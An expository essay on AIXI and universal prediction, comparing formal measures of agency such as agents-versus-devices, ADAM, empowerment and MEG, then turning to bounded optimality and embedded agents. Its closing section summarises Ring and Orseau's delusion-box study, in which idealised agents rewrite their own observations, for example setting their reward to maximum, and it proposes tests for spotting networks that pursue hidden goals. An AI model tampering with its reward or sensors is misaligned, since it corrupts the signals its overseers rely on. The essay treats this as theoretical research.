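Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, connects this stage with AIXI. It says that pretraining on internet-scale data can be viewed as an approximation to universal compression that improves with scale.

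The first step of the argument is mathematically sound. Suppose a 3-bit program prints 0000… and a 5-bit program prints 0101…, and we train a network on sequences from these two programs, with each program's bits chosen by coin flips. The 3-bit program comes up four times as often. After a single 0, the network minimises its average loss by giving another 0 a probability of 80 per cent, exactly as a Bayesian would using the universal prior's weights for these two programs. The network learns the weights from how often each sequence occurs, without being given the programs or their lengths.

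The second step is to sample from all programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs. Genewein and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that training this way could in principle reach the universal limit. Reaching it would take unlimited data, a large enough network and a training method that finds the best settings. Any particular trained network does a limited amount of computation per prediction, so it is computable and cannot equal Solomonoff's predictor.

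The analogy is weakest at the third step, which replaces random programs with text from the internet. People wrote most of that text for their own purposes, and nothing ensures that its patterns occur in proportion to 2^(−K). A network with the lowest possible loss on this text would predict similar text very well but might do poorly on sequences that are rare in it. Genewein and colleagues partly address this when they discuss the choice of reference machine, suggesting that the practical remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources. This is a reasonable way to build a useful predictor, but it means that developers choose the prior by choosing the data.

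For the last step, from prediction to action, Genewein and colleagues cite Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. The supporting theorems apply to agents that keep learning from their own actions and, in the repaired versions, never stop exploring. A pretrained model has learned mainly from records of human behaviour, and AIQI can fail when it learns from behaviour other than its own. Later training with rewards brings a model closer to the theorems' conditions, but this training usually ends before the model is put into use.

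Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. It should therefore be compared either with a network's design and training method, or with a trained model after AIXI has seen the same data.

The available measurements do not show how close pretraining comes to Solomonoff's universal predictor, which nobody can compute. They show that performance often improves along approximate power laws as developers add data, parameters and computing, and that base models that compress better tend to score higher on benchmarks. A tester could measure the distance to an ideal predictor for a smaller class of sources. For example, CTW gives the exact Bayesian prediction on sequences from randomly drawn suffix trees, so a network's extra loss on them would show how far it falls short.

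Genewein and colleagues conclude that the theory gives non-trivial reasons to think current methods could go far beyond human-level AI, but they call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and say fundamental shortcomings may yet appear. They write that today's models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. They also leave open whether training with rewards, or software that makes a model search and plan, supplies the decision-making that AIXI adds to its predictor.

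## Deciding whether a system is an agent

Υ gives a score to anything that responds to inputs, whether or not it pursues a goal. Even a stone scores above zero when treated as a policy that always does nothing, because some environments reward every policy. We need a different kind of definition to decide whether a system is an agent.

Many formal criteria for agency start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical stance and the intentional stance. We take the physical stance when we predict a falling stone's motion from the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we predict a chess player's moves by asking what a rational player who wants to win would do. Either stance can be applied to almost anything, so a criterion has to specify when the intentional stance gives the better explanation.

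### Devices and goal-seekers

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed to settle this by comparing predictions. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. They call it an agent if we describe it by a goal, and work out its outputs by finding the best actions for that goal. An observer records what the system does and calculates how probable this behaviour is under a weighted mixture of devices, M_d, and under a weighted mixture of agents, M_g. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

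P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

As in text compression, behaviour with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. Suppose a system's behaviour takes 40 bits when we model the system as a device and 25 bits when we model it as an agent. The behaviour is then 2^15, or about 33,000, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is 99.997 per cent.

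In the universal version, the device mixture contains every device that a program can describe, weighted as in the universal prior. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting goals in the same way, which amounts to running AIXI in reverse, inferring the reward from the behaviour that maximises it. No program can compute these mixtures exactly, and the description lengths depend on the reference machine. If the device description is 15 bits shorter on another machine, the odds become even. The invariance theorem allows both lengths to change, so even changes of at most 8 bits each could reverse the odds, because 40 could fall to 32 while 25 rose to 33.

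The choice of machine can determine the odds between the two explanations even when the record is long. It has less and less effect on predictions because, as Orseau and colleagues point out, the universal mixture soon learns to predict any computable behaviour. The universal set of devices includes an interpreter, a program that reads a goal and works out the best actions. If those actions are computable, describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most the length of the interpreter in extra bits. Conversely, any deterministic device is a perfect agent for a contrived goal that rewards exactly what the device does. On a machine where both translations take 5 bits, the probability of agency stays between 3 and 97 per cent for all such systems, however long we watch them (assuming the agents make no mistakes).

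The speed prior weakens the first of these translations, because it penalises a device for the time it takes to work out the best actions. But if devices are penalised for planning time and agents are not, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. A 20-bit goal then counts as 40 bits, which lowers the odds in favour of agency by a factor of about a million. The observer chooses the size of this extra penalty.

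### Seven verdicts in a small maze

The experiments replaced both universal mixtures with small ones that a computer can evaluate. The experimenters moved a triangle along chosen paths through a maze with four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to their last move and the kind of cell directly ahead. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, or about 3 × 10^14 deterministic devices. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The program worked out the best moves for each goal and allowed for agents that sometimes choose another move.

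Suppose the triangle takes ten steps down an open corridor towards the red balloon, and each step is the only best move. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of about 1/44, which is 1/4 for the choice of goal times 1/11 for the unknown error rate. The device mixture, which learns from counts, gives the first step a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on, which multiply to 1/286. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

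The table gives the published costs converted to bits.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device, by 28.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent, by 9.9 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent, by 16.6 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device, by 36.7 |
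| Towards one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 132.9 | Device, by 39.9 |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent, by 49.3 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, by 3.6 |

(For the path along the walls, the published probability implies a lead of 24.9 bits instead of 36.7. Both strongly favour a device.)

The detour shows that the method can recognise an inefficient agent. But the two rows for the same path differ by 89 bits only because one set of agents can change goals and the other cannot. The observer's list of possible agents therefore determines the result.

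The same applies to the triangle that turns at walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls", and that it seems to lose this agency once we have a simple rule for its behaviour. The experiment did not compare these two explanations, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The devices also could not sense the direction of a balloon. If they could have, "move towards magenta" would have been a short device description, and the lead of 9.9 bits might have disappeared.

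The odds also do not show whether either explanation fits the moves well. For the 100 random moves, the probabilities are 92 per cent for a device and 8 per cent for an agent, but a model that gives each of the four moves an equal chance needs exactly 2 bits per step, or 200 bits in total, which is fewer than either mixture needs.

### Thermostats and Go programs

Orseau and colleagues also discuss two of Dennett's harder examples without calculating a score. A thermostat is borderline because describing it as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead, is much simpler to describe as an agent. "It wants to win at Go" is short, whereas describing the network as a device means listing a huge number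 of apparently arbitrary weights.

Quantifying the Go example would require knowing the best move in every recorded position, which nobody can work out for the full-sized game. For any player that makes mistakes, the short description would also keep its advantage for only a limited number of moves. Suppose a deterministic network with 4 million weights of 16 bits each finds the single best move half the time, with 200 legal moves to choose from. An observer who knows only its goal still needs about 4.8 bits to specify each move. The weights take 64 million bits to describe, but after that they predict every move. After about 13 million moves, the device description is shorter overall, although the network has played in the same way throughout. An observer could avoid this by describing the network's mistakes better, but the description of the agent would then have to include some of the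 weights.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, starts from how hard it would be to do as well by chance. For an agent G and a utility function U, which assigns a value to outcomes, she defines

g(G|U) = −log Pr_{π∈ξ} [U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

Here G* is the policy the agent follows, and ⌈G⌉ is the boundary across which it receives inputs and sends outputs. The probability is the chance that a policy π, drawn at random from the distribution ξ and put inside the same boundary, would do at least as well on U. With logarithms to base 2, one random policy in 1,024 gives g = 10. The degree of agency is then

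g(G|U) − K(U)

so the system gets no credit for success at a goal that takes as many bits to describe as the success is rare.

Suppose a game-playing program has a shortest description of 60 bits, and ξ favours short programs in the same way as the universal prior.

| Goal | Random policies that do as well | g | K(U) | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | About one in a billion (2^−30) | 30 | 12 | 18 |
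| Win within 20 moves | About one in a trillion (2^−40) | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Do exactly what this program does | 2^−60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Kosoy assigns each goal a probability proportional to 2^(−K(U)) divided by the chance of doing as well. "Win" is therefore 8 times as probable as "win within 20 moves" and about 260,000 times as probable as the contrived goal.

The result depends on ξ favouring short programs. Suppose every sequence of 50 moves were equally likely, with four options per move. Only one sequence in 2^100 would match the program's moves exactly, so the contrived goal would score 100 − 60 = 40, easily the highest score.

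*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives a later version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It looks for the combination of goal and prior beliefs that best explains a policy as an attempt to maximise expected reward, and subtracts the complexity of that combination. AIXI's score is infinite. No computable policy can score much more than the length of its shortest program, because a random draw could produce that program. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

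Under this limit, even perfect play at a game can count for little agency. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every continuation is short, although it would take an extremely long time to run. If it needs 400 bits, and the rules of chess plus the aim of winning need 350, perfect play counts for at most about 50 bits of agency. In a bounded version of her measure, Kosoy also counts running time and memory, so that a policy gets credit for results that would otherwise take a lot of computation.

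Kosoy points out that changing the reference machine changes ADAM by at most a constant, which is not true of Υ. As with K, this bound helps only when the score is large. A 200-bit translator could reduce a score of 18 to nothing but would hardly change a score of 10,000.

The score cannot be calculated, because K(U) and the chance of drawing a given policy from the universal distribution are both uncomputable. ADAM also requires a search over all computable goals. Even for one simple goal in a finite game, finding a shorter description of the goal raises the estimated score, and finding another program that plays as well lowers it. If we sample a million random policies and none does as well as the system, we can be 95 per cent confident only that g is at least about 18. Confirming a g of 100 this way would take more than 10^30 draws.

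*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives no estimate for a real system and leaves many of ADAM's mathematical properties open. Kosoy conjectures that most randomly generated policies score low. She has not shown whether three similar definitions of the measure agree up to a constant. She also conjectured that any two goals for which the same policy is AIXI are nearly equivalent, but later noted that this is false as stated, though another version may be true.

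Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal a system's goal, because any behaviour is optimal for some contrived goal. ADAM gives that contrived goal a score near zero. It is still an open question whether the remaining good explanations will always give the same goal for a highly agentic system. Kosoy expects no unique answer for a rock.

### Empowerment

Some criteria avoid Kolmogorov complexity altogether but are intractable. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much influence a system's actions could have on what happens to it. *Metric of agency*, a set of unsigned research notes, includes it as one component of a proposed agency function. In that notation, the empowerment over the next n steps is

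max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

I is the mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the state that follows it, or the number of bits you learn about the actions by observing that state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. If the world is deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the system can reach in n actions. A robot that can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, which falls to zero if someone locks it in one room.

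With 10 actions and 20 steps, there are 10^20 action sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. In a world with randomness, it would also have to compute a distribution of final states for each sequence.

Some cases have a shortcut. On an open grid where a robot can stay put or move in four directions, there are about 10^14 sequences of 20 steps, but they end in only 841 different cells. By updating a list of reachable cells after each step, a program can find the answer, 9.7 bits, almost at once. The shortcut fails when there are too many states to list, as with camera images, or when chance affects the outcome of each step.

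For larger problems, researchers use variational approximations. They train a model q to guess which actions the system took from the starting state and the final state. The better the guesses, the more information the final state must contain about the actions. For any way of choosing action sequences,

I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n}) ≥ H(Aⁿ) + average of log₂ q(Aⁿ | first state, final state)

where H is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the result. Suppose the system picks one of eight sequences with equal probability, and each leads to a different state. The true information is 3 bits. A model that always gives the correct sequence a probability of one half yields an estimate of 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and a perfect model yields 3.

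The estimate is a lower bound, and we usually don't know how far it is below the true value. A low result may mean that the system has little influence or that the model predicts poorly. Training must also find a good way of choosing the actions. If one rare sequence opens a door to a hundred new rooms and training never finds it, the estimate leaves out those rooms. The system with the higher estimate may therefore have the lower true value, as with other scores that we can approximate only from below. But researchers can calculate empowerment exactly in small worlds, unlike K, and measure the estimate's error there.

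Even an exact value of empowerment would not show whether a system is an agent in Dennett's sense, because empowerment depends on what the system could do, not on what it actually does. A robot arm that assembles a clock has the same empowerment as an identical arm in the same position that moves at random. A system with zero empowerment cannot affect anything, so it cannot steer towards a goal, but a high value shows only that a system has the means to steer towards one.

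### Measuring goal-directedness without a universal prior

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a criterion that is computable in practice, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It asks how much better we can predict a system's actions if we know its supposed goal than if we guess at random. For a single decision among m actions, it can be written

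MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/m)]

where a is an action the system takes and π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility. A higher β means a stronger preference for better actions, and β = 0 means choosing evenly among all of them.

Suppose one of four actions achieves the goal and the other three are useless. A system that always takes the useful action gets the maximum of 2 bits. One that takes it 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the rest, gets 1.37 bits. One that takes it a quarter of the time, again picking evenly among the rest otherwise, gets 0, since knowing the goal doesn't help us predict what it will do. A system that always avoids the useful action, and picks evenly among the others, gets 0.42 bits because it is still responding to the goal, though in the wrong direction.

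MacDermott and colleagues proved two properties of MEG. Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change the result, because β adjusts. If a system cannot influence a variable, its MEG for goals about that variable is zero, as it should be, since any behaviour is equally good for such a goal. They also adapted algorithms from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's rewards from its behaviour. They ran small experiments on various policies in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

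MEG does not need the universal prior because the user supplies what the prior would have covered, including a causal model of the system and its surroundings, the variables that count as its decisions, the variables its goal may concern, and a set of candidate utility functions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* recommends using the choice of goal variables to guard against contrived goals. If the goal may concern only states of the world, and not the system's own actions, it cannot simply reward the system for acting as it does.

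The defence depends on which variables are listed. Suppose a triangle moves clockwise around a block of four cells in an open maze. A goal that assigns equal value to those four cells explains why the triangle never leaves them, but not why it moves clockwise, since reversing would keep it there too. The score is 1 bit per step out of a possible 2. If the state also includes the cell the triangle came from, a goal can reward continuing clockwise, and the score rises to 2 bits. The triangle's behaviour is the same in both cases, and a user could defend either description of the state.

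MEG also compares the goal only with random choice, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical explanation. A thermostat can therefore get a high MEG for keeping a room warm, even if a simple switching rule predicts its behaviour equally well. MEG measures how well a goal explains behaviour, but determining whether the goal is the better explanation requires a second calculation.

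MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG to neural networks next. They suggested letting the candidate goals depend on a network's hidden states, the numbers it calculates between input and output, to use evidence from inside the system as well as its behaviour. In a network with thousands of such numbers, a flexible set of candidate goals could fit almost any behaviour, so researchers would need to check their choice of goals on data they had not used for fitting.

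### Where the system begins and ends

All these criteria require someone to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that whether any system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a collection of arbitrary commitments like this one that an observer makes before measuring anything. They argue that each of four properties an agent is supposed to have depends on the frame.

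An agent must have individuality, meaning that we can separate it from its surroundings, but nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. Abel and colleagues argue that in some cases two plausible choices of causal variables lead to opposite conclusions about whether the causal model contains an agent.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. For example, a chess player might secretly receive moves from a computer through an earpiece. If we draw the boundary around the person alone, the earpiece is an input, and the rule "play the move you hear" predicts every move and takes only a few bits to describe. By the test in *Agents and Devices*, the person is then a device. If the boundary also includes the computer, the only input is the position on the board. "It wants to win" may then be by far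 the shortest explanation, in which case the person and computer together are an agent.

Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. In Kosoy's formula, the symbol ⌈G⌉ represents the boundary. She asks what should count as a human's inputs and outputs. She suggests light on the retina and muscle contractions, or signals at the surface of the brain, and wonders whether inner monologue should be included. To solve this, she proposes combining ADAM with a theory of which computations the universe is running, so that a search could detect agents without their locations being specified in advance. She describes the plan as informal and does not know how it would turn out for humans.

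Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that a claim about agency should specify its frame. That doesn't make agency a matter of taste. A train's speed also depends on a frame, and passengers and people on the platform can convert one measurement into the other. The comparison is imperfect because agency has no such conversion rule. But a case in which two plausible frames disagree doesn't show that such frames usually disagree, and they may well agree about a falling stone or a person looking for lost keys. A researcher can test this by repeating the measurement with different system boundaries and reporting whether the verdict changes.

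### Disputed cases

None of the published results described here settles a case that was still in dispute after people had simply looked at the system. In the maze, anyone could see from the paths that one went straight to a balloon and another went round in circles. The triangle that turns at walls comes closest to a disputed case, but the agent mixture did not include the goal in question. Dennett's thermostat remained an informal example. Many theorems and conjectures about ADAM still have to be worked out, and the experiments with MEG used small worlds in which the researchers could choose the policies.

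Disputes over whether a system is an agent tend to arise where its descriptions as a device and as an agent are about equally short. If a thermostat's behaviour takes 24 bits to describe as a device and 22 as an agent, the odds are 4 to 1 for an agent, but a change of programming language that adds 2 bits to the agent description alone makes them even. When the gap is thousands of bits, the choice of language hardly matters, but in familiar cases most people will already agree on whether the system is an agent.

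A criterion could be more useful for systems that people cannot judge by looking, such as a large neural network that behaves sensibly in every test but might be pursuing an unintended goal. For such a system, the gap could be large without being obvious. To find out whether a criterion works on these systems, one team could train some networks to pursue a hidden goal in many different mazes, and train others to copy the resulting moves in the mazes used for testing. A second team, not told which networks were which, would then use the criterion to try to tell them apart. Until this has been tested, the user has to judge whether the list of candidate goals includes the right one, and that may be what is in dispute.

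## Reasoning from an ideal that cannot be computed

A definition may help people think about real systems even if it gives no usable score for them. Defenders of AIXI and of universal intelligence, Υ, often make this claim about both. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use "unbounded analysis" to mean studying how a program would behave with unlimited computing power. Their standard example of its value comes from chess.

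### Poe, Shannon and chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that someone must be hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular move follows from a chess position and the opponent may do anything. He concluded that no arrangement of gears could determine the next move.

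Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess explains how a program could find the best move. The program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, and then works backwards. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reach either a win or a loss for White. After the second, Black can reach either a win for White or a draw. If Black replies as well as possible, the first move loses and the second draws, so White plays the second. The program can handle any choice the opponent makes because it has considered every reply. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

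No computer can complete this search, and Shannon then described a practical program that looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, but the full search had already defined what a chess program should try to compute, so people could check shortcuts against it. One shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows that the move is no better than one already examined. With 35 legal moves in every position, looking eight moves ahead (four by each player) gives about 2.3 trillion lines of play. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning examines about 3 million of them and still finds the same value as examining them all.

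The case for unbounded analysis is that a faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he had no idea how a machine could play chess. Anyone who cannot describe a solution even for an unlimited computer does not yet understand the problem. But describing a solution may still leave most of the work undone, as the 47 years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue's victory show.

A large enough computer could finish Shannon's chess search, but no ordinary computer of any size can run AIXI. No shortcut like alpha-beta pruning can reproduce AIXI's choices either, because a program that always chose AIXI's actions would make AIXI computable. Engineers can therefore only build programs that sometimes act differently from AIXI, and whether those differences matter is open to debate.

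### Clarifying, bounding and exposing failures

An ideal that cannot be computed may clarify a problem, set a limit on what any system can do, or reveal a failure that more computing power would not fix.

An ideal clarifies a problem only if it specifies the hard part. "Choose the move with the greatest goodness" does not solve chess unless someone defines goodness. AIXI meets this condition because its formula specifies how an agent should learn about an unknown world and plan for reward. Some unbounded solutions are fully specified but assume away the difficulty. For example, suppose we want to know how an agent could judge whether a successor it plans to build will share its goals. If we let the agent simulate the successor exactly, the agent must be larger than the successor, so we learn nothing about how it could judge a more capable one.

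Mistakes in unbounded analysis can also go unnoticed for a long time because nobody can run the program and see it fail. Researchers regarded Pareto optimality as evidence in AIXI's favour for over a decade before Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property.

The limits AIXI sets are less informative than they sound. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI to characterise the greatest possible data efficiency, meaning the most that any system can learn from a given amount of experience. This limit applies to an average over all computable environments, and they note that a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark. They also list physical and logical limits on superintelligence, such as the speed of light and the halting problem, but concede that it is hard to tell from these whether a particular feat, such as "curing"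 ageing, is possible.

Impossibility proofs set firmer limits. For example, the proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence applies to every predictor anyone will ever build, however large.

If an ideal agent with perfect learning and planning still does something its designers did not want, the fault must lie in its goal or its situation, and a faster computer will not remove it. The ideal agent can differ from real systems and still reveal such a failure, as long as the failure does not depend on those differences.

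### Whether an ideal has to be approachable

Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, because otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". The original AIXI can fail this requirement, but their repaired, near-optimal version meets it.

Their condition makes sense for someone who wants to build ever better approximations to the ideal. If no sequence of computable answers converges to the ideal, extra computing power may not bring them any closer to it. But meeting the condition is hardly enough for practical use. A predictor has to give its next prediction before the next observation arrives, and as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out, we cannot wait forever for more accurate approximations.

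Some uses of an ideal do not require the condition. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) deliberately used uncomputable agents because only such agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy, a guarantee they considered useful for studying the theoretical limits of computable agents. A proof that an ideal agent would cheat can be sound even if nobody can approximate the agent. The condition therefore applies to designing by approximation, but it is too strict as a general test of whether we can learn anything from an ideal.

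### Approximations that never agree

An ideal that passes Leike and Hutter's test may still lose its most attractive properties when engineers approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) develops this objection for the universal prior.

The prior's two main problems are that it depends on the choice of reference machine and that no program can compute it. Defenders' standard replies are that the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely converge as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate the prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) applies the second reply to language models. Neth argues that the two replies do not work together, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

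Two predictors are sure to converge only if they agree about which outcomes have zero probability. All universal priors agree about this. But every computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence, the one that always contradicts its predictions, and different predictors can rule out different sequences.

For example, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Another starts by giving equal probability to fair coin tosses and to an endless row of zeros. If the data consist only of zeros, the second predictor gives the next zero a probability of 99.95 per cent after ten bits, while the first gives it 50 per cent however long the data run. Better predictors can also fail to converge with Solomonoff's, although nobody would propose the coin-toss predictor as an approximation to it. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that if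 one predictor allows for something that another rules out, the first must give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

Giving the approximation more computing time as the data arrive does not solve the problem. If a program sets the schedule, the approximation and its schedule together are still one computable predictor, and there is some computable sequence that it fails to predict.

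We could limit ourselves to approximations that agree about what is impossible. They would converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance. Neth considers this drawback too serious, because the universal prior was supposed to assume only that the world is computable.

A defender might answer that the approximations are only calculating tools and that the universal prior still describes the agent's real beliefs. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma if an agent could hold such beliefs. But a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make an uncomputable prior the agent's real one.

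The argument refutes the claim that an approximation inherits the objectivity of the universal prior, but it does not show that approximations usually disagree about the data we care about. Two predictors that both learn every sequence a program can generate in polynomial time will eventually agree on all those sequences, even if they differ on others. Neth acknowledges that the result does not surprise subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as an expression of personal assumptions. His conclusion that an essentially uncomputable prior is useless as a guide to inference and design goes too far for people willing to make such assumptions openly.

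### Getting closer in one respect

Engineers who cannot reach an ideal often try to satisfy as many of its conditions as possible. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that this can backfire. When one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make the outcome worse. Suppose a monopoly runs a polluting factory and keeps production low to raise its prices. Breaking up the monopoly brings the market closer to the ideal of perfect competition, but it also increases production. If nobody can control the pollution, the extra damage may exceed the benefit of lower prices.

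The same can happen to an agent that approximates AIXI. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per move by tidying a room. It believes that a door four moves away leads to a prize worth 20 points, but the door actually opens onto a staircase, and a fall would lose the robot 50 points. If the robot plans only two moves ahead, it never considers the door and keeps tidying, but if it plans five moves ahead, it walks through the door and falls. Planning further ahead brings the robot closer to AIXI, but it does harm here because the robot's model is wrong.

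Vadinský's tests of MC-AIXI point both ways. Looking further ahead raised the program's average score, but letting it learn a larger model did not.

The theory of the second best implies that partial improvements can fail, not that they usually do. Genewein and colleagues point out that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, though simple versions need rapidly growing resources for each gain. This guarantee applies when one algorithm is given more resources, but not when an engineer improves an agent's planning without changing its model. The whole agent therefore still has to be tested, even if its design resembles AIXI.

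### An ideal for limited machines

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different ideal in 1995, called bounded optimality. Instead of asking for the best action in each situation, they asked for the best program that a given machine can run. In symbols,

ℓ* = arg max V(ℓ, M, E, U)

where M is the machine, E the environments in which the agent will work and U the designer's measure of success. V is the average success of program ℓ when it runs on M in those environments. The maximum covers only programs that fit on M. If a program thinks for too long and misses an opportunity, the delay lowers its V.

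Suppose a machine has two seconds to sort each letter on a conveyor belt. A quick method of reading addresses takes one second and is right 80 per cent of the time, while a careful method takes three seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. An agent with unlimited computing power would use the careful method. On this machine, every letter would pass before the careful method finished, so the best program uses the quick one. On a machine twice as fast, the careful method takes 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice.

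Finding the exact best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. The factor must not grow as the problems become harder.

Bounded optimality fits engineering better than AIXI does, because some machine can always run the best program. But finding that program may be just as impractical, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of memory. The designer must also specify the environments. If E contains every computable environment, weighted by the universal prior, V becomes uncomputable, just as AIXI is.

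Bounded optimality therefore suits a designer who knows the machine and the task, while AIXI is more useful for asking whether a problem would remain no matter what machine was used.

### Agents inside the world

AIXI considers every computable environment, but it is not computable itself, so none of these environments contains AIXI. It cannot consider the hypothesis that the world includes another AIXI, or that its own reasoning runs on a machine in the world.

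Suppose a heavy weight hangs over a robot's computer and the robot can release it. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict that rewards will stop if it does, but none includes the reason, which is that the weight would destroy the process that chooses the robot's actions. AIXI treats that process as something outside the world that exchanges signals with it. More computing power would not help, because the failure is in the definition.

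Computable agents can have the same problem. AIXItl, for example, considers only programs that run for at most t steps per cycle. It needs far more than t steps itself, so it cannot include a full simulation of itself among those programs.

One repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015 and that Kim and Lee's result also relies on. The oracle must avoid contradictions when a program queries it about the program's own output. Suppose a program queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer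 is allowed.

Agents that share such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a reflective oracle can be limit computable, so this repair is compatible with Leike and Hutter's condition. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) shows recent interest in the construction.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that considers whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about other agents. The universal prior favours universes that contain similar agents, because one description can serve for several agents, which makes the description of the whole universe shorter.

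This changes how the agent behaves towards its copies. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so classical game theory recommends defecting. But suppose an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability q. It then expects to earn 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent), as it is with an exact copy, for which q is 1.

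This way of reasoning is called evidential decision theory because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the other player will do. Causal decision theorists reject it when the choice cannot influence the other player. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among those the agents consider, the agents' play approaches a kind of equilibrium based on evidential reasoning. Whether such cooperation is rational depends on which decision theory is right, an older dispute that the proof does not settle.

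Genewein and colleagues describe this work as addressing AIXI's failure to consider itself or other AIXIs. The work applies to an ideal agent with access to a reflective oracle, so an engineer still has to find out which of the agent's properties hold in a system without one.

### The delusion box

An agent in the real world may also be able to interfere with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau studied this by imagining a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. In each cycle the agent can send the box a short program that rewrites the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

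They compared four agents that reason like AIXI but have different goals.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Replaces its observations with an easily predictable sequence |
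| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Avoids constant use of it |

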